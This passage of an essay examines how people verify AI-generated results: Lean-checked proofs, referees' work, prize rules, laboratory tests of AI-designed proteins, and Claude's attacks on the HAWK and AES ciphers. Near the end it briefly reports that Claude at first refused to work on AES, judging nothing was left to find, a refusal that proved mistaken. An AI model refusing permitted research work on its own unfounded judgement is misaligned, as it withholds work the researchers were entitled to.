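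DeMillo and Lipton are therefore wrong that a machine's proof must be a dead end. But two specialists needed nearly three months to get this far with one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and few of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October will get as much attention.

### What referees do besides checking

Fukui divides a referee's work into five tasks. Editors had little reason to separate them while the same few people did all five. Fukui argues that a kernel does all of one task and part of another.

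| The referee's question | What Lean contributed for Navier–Stokes | What it left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the argument free of gaps? | A check of every step in the Lean version | Checking the written version, which doesn't match it |
| Does it prove what it says it does? | A check that the proof establishes the formal statement | Comparing that statement with Clay's |
| Is it new and important? | Nothing | Very little, since Clay had chosen the problem in 2000 |
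| Can other people understand and use it? | Nothing | Rewriting and simplifying the proof |
| Who deserves the credit? | Nothing | A dispute involving two AI companies and several mathematicians |

Fukui thinks the most important review now happens before anyone has a proof, when people decide what the formal statement should say. He proposes a public register of open problems in Lean, to which anyone could submit a proof. This would work well for famous problems. But in most papers, mathematicians choose their own theorems, often while working on the proof, so nobody could have vetted the statements in advance. As Fukui says, a statement chosen by the person who proves it deserves more scrutiny.

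A finished proof that few people understand also leaves what Fukui calls an understanding debt. People can be sure the theorem is true, but they can't apply the proof's method to another problem until somebody understands why it works. Even if an AI system writes an excellent explanation, he says, the debt remains until people can use the ideas.

Tao separates the work by stage:

1. Someone finds a proof.
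2. People or machines verify it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result becomes part of the standard theory, usually with a better proof than the first one.

Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. When people did all the work, progress at one stage usually helped with the others. A mathematician who spent years on a hard problem also developed techniques, trained students and gave talks. Counting solved problems was therefore a reasonable way to measure progress, but it isn't when a machine can finish the first two stages over a weekend.

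Mathematicians can now be very sure of a result they understand poorly. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three new results from most to least "digested". The first, about fluids without viscosity, had a readable proof as well as a Lean version. The generalised Riemann hypothesis came last, although several proof-checking kernels accepted its proof within a day.

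Competition tempts researchers to postpone explaining their proofs. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes researchers using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they can explain it. According to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had planned to spend longer on their papers about related equations, but released them early after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he called "AI slop".

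### Whether to accept a proof that nobody understands

Gamburd thinks the danger lies in what mathematicians accept rather than in what machines produce. He distinguishes a certificate, which makes a statement certain, from a demonstration, which shows someone why it is true. On this view, a certificate can settle whether a theorem is true, but the theorem becomes part of mathematics only through what mathematicians do with it. Gamburd argues that if they publish, reward and build on a theorem that none of them understands, they will hold it on authority, as medieval Christians held articles of faith.

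Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't checked. Gamburd responds by comparing an ordinary published proof to a promissory note, because anyone with the training could ask to see the argument. A proof too long or too strange for anyone to follow can't be checked this way. By this standard, the Navier–Stokes proof never had to be taken on faith, because people could read it, and within weeks some specialists were working through it in detail.

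The comparison with faith is weak even for proofs that nobody can read, because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat a Lean check, while a medieval villager couldn't repeat a revelation. OpenAI also doesn't own Lean, so a company that finds a proof can't simply declare it correct. But Gamburd is right that repeating the check gives people certainty without understanding.

Gamburd also says that for three centuries, apart from a few contested cases, mathematicians understood whatever they certified. The classification of finite simple groups complicates this claim. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that they had finished it, but one part remained open until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages. The proof is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui writes that no referee ever read all of it. Gamburd could reply that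 someone understood each part. That does distinguish it from a proof that no one understands at all, but mathematicians have still long accepted theorems whose full proofs no single person knew.

In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2021), the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli argues that a mathematician can be justified in believing a theorem without having a correct proof. The mathematician does need an argument that trained people can understand and share, that meets the community's standards, and that competent people have checked and accepted as a proof. The argument may still contain an error that everyone has missed.

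This fits Kempe's readers in the 1880s well, since they were reasonable but mistaken. It also has the strange result that a reader who followed Kempe's faulty argument would have had a mathematical justification for the four colour theorem, while someone who knew only that a kernel had accepted a proof about Navier–Stokes would have none, despite much stronger evidence. One way to make sense of this is to read De Toffoli as describing what it takes to *contribute* to mathematics, which requires an argument that other people can examine and reuse. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true should prefer the kernel's check.

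### What the Clay rules measure

The Clay Institute needs a rule for when a problem counts as solved because it pays a million dollars for a solution. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, a solution must appear in an approved academic outlet, survive at least two years of scrutiny and gain broad acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day of the announcement, the two years would run until September 2028. Gamburd reports that Clay has already said the problem has "apparently been settled".

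These rules treat acceptance as evidence of correctness. The evidence is reasonably good, because specialists have two years to look for mistakes and a large prize gives them a reason to. Publication alone would be a poor test, as Mochizuki's published but disputed proof of the abc conjecture shows. But Kempe's proof, whose error went unnoticed for eleven years, would probably have passed all three tests.

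A kernel would have rejected Kempe's argument at the faulty step. Fukui therefore thinks the Clay rules belong to a time when nobody could check correctness directly, and that this time has ended for problems with an agreed formal statement. This is right if the prize is only for a correct answer. But the delay also gives people time to understand the solution and work out who deserves credit, which matters here because Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Clay could separate the two purposes by certifying an answer as soon as several kernels accept it and awarding the money later.

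### Rationing attention

After a kernel has checked the proofs, mathematicians still have to decide which of many correct results to read. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) say that AI-generated papers are adding to the pressure on a publication system that was already "strained to the breaking point". DeMillo and Lipton argue that posting hundreds of papers online doesn't oblige anyone to read them, and that whoever produces a result has to show that it matters. They challenge AI companies to choose one theorem and send someone to explain it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable proposals for short talks. Tao similarly suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result in a journal if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

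A talk is a good test of whether the speaker understands a proof, but not of whether the proof is correct. Kempe could no doubt have given an excellent talk on his flawed proof. Tao's rule would also keep a correct and useful theorem out of journals until someone could explain it. A journal would have had to reject the first version of the Riemann hypothesis proof, whose author said that he hadn't mastered all the mathematics around it. Mathematicians could still have used the theorem, because the Lean files were public.

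The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have adopted a version of this idea for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a careless one can damage their reputations. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

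Despite these rules, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 in earlier years. If every video lasted ten minutes, watching them all would take about 277 hours. The total might have been higher without the limit of five. The videos are also useful, because a reviewer can learn a good deal from watching an author try to explain the hardest step for a few minutes.

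Some researchers also want to change what employers reward. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty. They ask hiring committees to consider, besides any earlier works, no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test how well the candidate understands them. A candidate would then gain little from a fourth paper and might do better to spend the time learning to explain the first three.

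## Checking AI claims about the physical world

Lean's kernels could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day because the files contained everything needed to check it. If an AI system claims that a new protein binds to a molecule on cancer cells, someone could enter the measurements in Lean, and the kernel could confirm that the statistics follow from them. But someone would still have to go to a laboratory to find out whether a technician put the right sample in the tube and whether the instrument was working, because a kernel can't check either.

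Measurements also cover only the cases tested, whereas a proof can cover every whole number. When an instrument is new, scientists may face the experimenters' regress, where they can't tell whether the instrument is faulty or the claim is false. An empirical check therefore usually rules out some of the ways a claim could be wrong and leaves others open.

### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

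The weakest check is to rerun the analysis on the original data. This catches programming errors and figures that don't match the data, but it can't show that the data are reliable. If someone contaminated the samples, for example, a correct rerun will reproduce the resulting error.

Testing the claim on fresh data also helps rule out results that are due to chance. A model that tries 10,000 useless ideas on one dataset will find about 500 that pass the usual 5 per cent test of significance. Only about 25 of those would pass on new data. This check matters more as AI makes it easier to try many ideas. Fresh data don't help if the same badly adjusted instrument produced both datasets, or if the model had already seen the new data in training.

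A stronger check is an experiment whose outcome the claimant has already predicted. The claimant can't then reinterpret the claim to fit the result, and an unlikely prediction is hard to get right by luck. But the result may still be wrong if the laboratory has faulty equipment or staff who hope for a particular answer.

The strongest of the four checks is replication by another group that uses different instruments and has no stake in the claim. Only about half of the findings that the SCORE project retested this way passed. Even two unconnected groups can share an error, for example if both rely on the same standard method. The order of the four is only a rule of thumb, since a tiny replication can be weaker evidence than a large set of fresh data.

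*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), a study by an Anthropic researcher, included versions of all four checks. Two Claude models used open-source software to design small proteins, each meant to bind to one of 16 targets. For each target, a model submitted 30 designs, ranked from most to least promising. Two companies, Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California, made the proteins and tested them. One target clumped and stuck to the sensors, so the tests of its 120 designs were inconclusive. Of the other 1,320 designs, 354 (27 per cent) bound to their targets.

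Anyone can rerun the analysis, because Anthropic released the data behind each verdict. The designs also provided a new test of the confidence score that Claude used to choose them, which came from programs that predict how two proteins fit together. On an older public dataset, the score's average precision was 0.65. A perfect ordering gets 1 on this measure, and a random ordering gets roughly the share of designs that bind, which was about 0.11 in that dataset. On the new designs, a similar score reached 0.52, while a random ordering would have reached 0.31. The score still helped, but by less, partly because Claude had already discarded the designs with low scores.

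Claude's ranking served as the prediction. In the three main sets of campaigns, 49 per cent of the designs that Claude ranked first bound, compared with 28 per cent of all the designs. The two companies gave the same verdict on 89 per cent of the designs that both measured, but chance alone would have produced agreement on about 62 per cent, because most designs don't bind. Neither company saw the other's data or knew how Claude had ranked the designs. But Anthropic ordered both sets of tests, so tests by a rival's laboratory would be a stricter check.

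### How a laboratory measures binding

Both companies mainly used surface plasmon resonance, an optical method that detects molecules collecting on a surface. Adaptyv Bio fixed copies of a design to a sensor and washed the target protein over them at five concentrations, from 10 to 1,000 nanomolar (nM). If the target binds, the signal rises in a curve and levels off. When the target stops flowing, the signal falls as its molecules detach.

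The strength of binding is summed up by the dissociation constant, K_D, the concentration of target at which half of the binding sites are full. In the simplest case, at concentration C,

share of sites full = C / (C + K_D).

Claude's best design for a target called RBX1 had a K_D of 3.9 nM, so 10 nM of target would fill about 72 per cent of the design's binding sites. A design with a K_D of 10,000 nM would have only 9 per cent of its sites filled even at the highest concentration tested, and the test could easily miss that binding. "Doesn't bind" therefore means the laboratory saw no binding at the concentrations it tried.

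The instrument can also produce a signal without any binding. Twist Bioscience's readings for one design, meant to bind a Nipah virus protein, passed the company's quality test. But the signal jumped up and down in square steps, and the same steps appeared when the company tested an unrelated protein. The steps came from a change in the liquid that altered how it bends light. Adaptyv Bio saw no response when it tested the design. Shanehsazzadeh counted the design as a failure, but someone who had only Twist's figures might have reported a success.

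### OpenAI's protein designs

In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, work that specialised biology models usually do. It also reported laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences, the chains of building blocks that fold into those shapes, and helped choose which candidates to make.

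A company called Onava made and tested 322 of the designs and detected binding for 35 of them, or 10.9 per cent. *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, a Taiwanese news report (羅, 2026), gives the number for each target: 18 for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. More than half of the successes were against a single target. The one success against TrkA is the least secure. If the test wrongly detected binding in 1 of every 100 designs that don't bind, it would produce about three false successes. That would hardly change the total, but the TrkA result could easily be one of them.

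All 322 designs had scored well enough in a set of computer models to be made, yet about nine in ten showed no binding. A plausible design is therefore weak evidence that a particular protein works, though it is much more useful for deciding what to test. If each design had the same independent chance of binding, someone who made twenty would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds. According to Shanehsazzadeh, early projects had to screen between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find any that did.

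The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had a success rate of 19 per cent in its original paper. Newer specialised models from the research organisation Biohub did better, with 36 to 88 per cent for small proteins, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026). These comparisons are rough because success depends heavily on the target. Claude's designs bound to one target in 72 of 90 cases and to another in 3 of 90. A fair comparison needs the same targets and test. In Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, a researcher says that AI methods in his field usually lost their advantage once he compared them on equal terms with the best conventional ones.

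OpenAI's result supports the claim that GPT-6.2 can help to design proteins that bind, but it is little evidence that those proteins would work as medicines. A protein that binds to its target may also bind to many other things, break down in the blood or have no useful effect. 羅 notes that nobody has yet established the specificity, stability, biological activity or safety of these designs. Biohub tested more than binding with its designs for PD-L1, a protein that some cancers use to hold back the immune system. In laboratory tests, the designs blocked PD-L1 and restored signalling in T cells, a type of immune cell, but this is still far from treating a patient.

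### Ninety designs that failed

The clearest failure in the Claude study involved maltose-binding protein (MBP), from the bacterium *E. coli*. Shanehsazzadeh had chosen it to test Claude's abilities, not for its medical interest. In three campaigns, Claude submitted 90 designs as its best candidates, and none of them bound to MBP. Claude hadn't claimed that every design would bind, but a list of best candidates is useful only if some do.

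The test itself seems to have worked, because a protein already known to bind MBP did so under the same conditions. Without that control, a damaged target could have explained the failures. Bad luck is also a weak explanation. If each design had independently had a 5 per cent chance of binding, the chance of all 90 failing would have been only about 1 per cent.

Claude's confidence scores gave little warning about the MBP designs. Their median score was between 0.68 and 0.70, close to the 0.72 median for the VEGF-A designs, of which 54 out of 90 bound. The three programs that contributed to the score presumably learned from much the same public data on protein structures, so they may have shared the same mistake about MBP, and their agreement may have been less reassuring than it looked. Running two Claude models in three campaigns didn't expose the mistake, because all of them relied on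 the same kind of score.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method for signing digital messages. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Its designers, including researchers at Leiden University and a Dutch national research institute, meant it to stay secure even against quantum computers. HAWK had reached the third round of a competition run by the US standards agency NIST, after two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its researchers, working with Claude Mythos Preview, had found an attack that roughly halves the effective length of the key.

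This is a mathematical claim, but people confirmed it by experiment. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that someone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it to attack the scheme, but they hadn't shown whether anyone could find one. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one copy of the model dismissed the idea as infeasible, while another found a way to make it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to find the secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

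The two copies agreed that the attack worked, which alone would have been weak evidence. But Claude also wrote a program that carries out the whole attack. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that, within a few hours, the program finds the key for a weakened version of HAWK that the designers had provided as a challenge. Anyone can run the program and check whether the key it finds produces valid signatures, which a wrong key won't do, however convincing the argument for it.

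Anthropic also consulted academics and sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, at least four weeks before publishing it on 28 July. The designers had a strong reason to look for a flaw in the attack. PostQuantum.com reported in September that they withdrew HAWK the day after publication. Their own university, Leiden, publicised the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

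At the key sizes intended for real use, the attack would still take far too long to run, so the claim about those sizes depends on a calculation of how the amount of computation grows with key size. A successful run on a small version supports that calculation but doesn't replace it.

Two years of review had missed the weakness even though, as Cryptography Engineering stresses, the attack only extends well-known tools. The reviewers had in effect concluded that nobody had found a good attack so far. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how hard people have looked, and in 60 hours of work, which cost about $100,000, Claude apparently tried something that nobody had tried hard enough.

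### Where the work is piling up

Running the HAWK code takes hours, but testing a protein takes staff, materials and weeks, and a model can propose thousands more proteins in the meantime. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, over the past two years. Their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to 41 per cent, while about a quarter said it had shrunk.

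Checking also uses some of the time that AI saves. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46 per cent of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. These figures are the scientists' own estimates. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may include too many frequent users of AI. Many of its authors work for Google, which sells AI.

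Robots may help with some experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate some chemistry experiments, but that work with animals is much harder to automate.

It is less clear how often scientists check AI answers. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) looked at more than half a million messages that academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise. But a follow-up may just ask for clearer wording, and a scientist can check an answer in the laboratory without telling the chatbot.

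### Claims that are too costly to test

Some claims can't be tested directly for now. Alongside the HAWK attack, Anthropic published an attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. The full cipher scrambles a message in at least ten rounds, and the attack applies to a version with seven. Anthropic says it is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, but it still needs about 2^89 steps. A machine that did a million billion steps a second would take nearly 20,000 years to finish, so nobody can test the attack by running it.

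Claude needed about a week to find this attack. Two Anthropic researchers, who weren't experts in cryptography, took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Cryptography Engineering, however, says it isn't clear how much of the speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail. A formal proof might help, but an expert would still have to check that the theorem described the attack correctly.

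Often people can test a smaller version of the claim. Claude also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of a cipher called LEA. This attack runs on a desktop computer, so the researchers can pick a random key and watch the program recover it. They say they are much more confident in it than in the AES result. People can also test a random sample from a very long list of claims. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures, and materials scientists who looked at them judged them to be mostly junk, according to Understanding AI. Making all of them at a rate of one a day would take about 6,000 years, but testing a random hundred would be enough to estimate the share of good ones to within about ten percentage points.

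If even this is impossible, expert judgement may be all there is. It is most useful when the experts say what they have examined and how sure they are. A reader learns much more from "Two researchers spent a month on the AES argument and found no error, and nobody has run the attack" than from "verified".

Giving the claim a probability also helps, and the record of similar claims is a good place to start. Someone with an untested GPT-6.2 design, chosen in the same way as the 322, might begin at about 11 per cent and adjust for the target. If the claim has several parts, each needs its own probability. For example, if half of the proteins that bind do so without sticking to anything else, and one in five of those has the intended effect on cells, an untested design has about a 1 per cent chance of doing all three. The half and the one in five are invented, but writing them down helps a critic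 see exactly what to dispute.

Past records can mislead when something new happens. Claude at first refused to work on AES, saying there was nothing easy left to find in the most studied cipher in existence. This forecast was reasonable but seems to have been wrong. An expert with no comparable cases should give a wide range, such as 20 to 70 per cent, and say why.

Experts can also score predictions, commonly with the Brier score. This is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who said 90 per cent about a false claim scores 0.81, and someone who said 60 per cent scores 0.36. Over many claims, forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Scoring only works if somebody eventually tests some of the claims, which is a good reason for a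 laboratory to spend part of its budget testing a random selection and not only the most promising candidates.

People may have to act on a claim before they know whether it is true. For example, replacing a cipher might cost £1 million, while keeping it would cost £100 million if a suspected weakness were real. Replacing it is then worthwhile on average if the chance of a real weakness exceeds 1 per cent. A company that puts the chance at 5 per cent and replaces the cipher hasn't accepted the claim, and probably expects it to turn out false. It can keep checking the claim afterwards.
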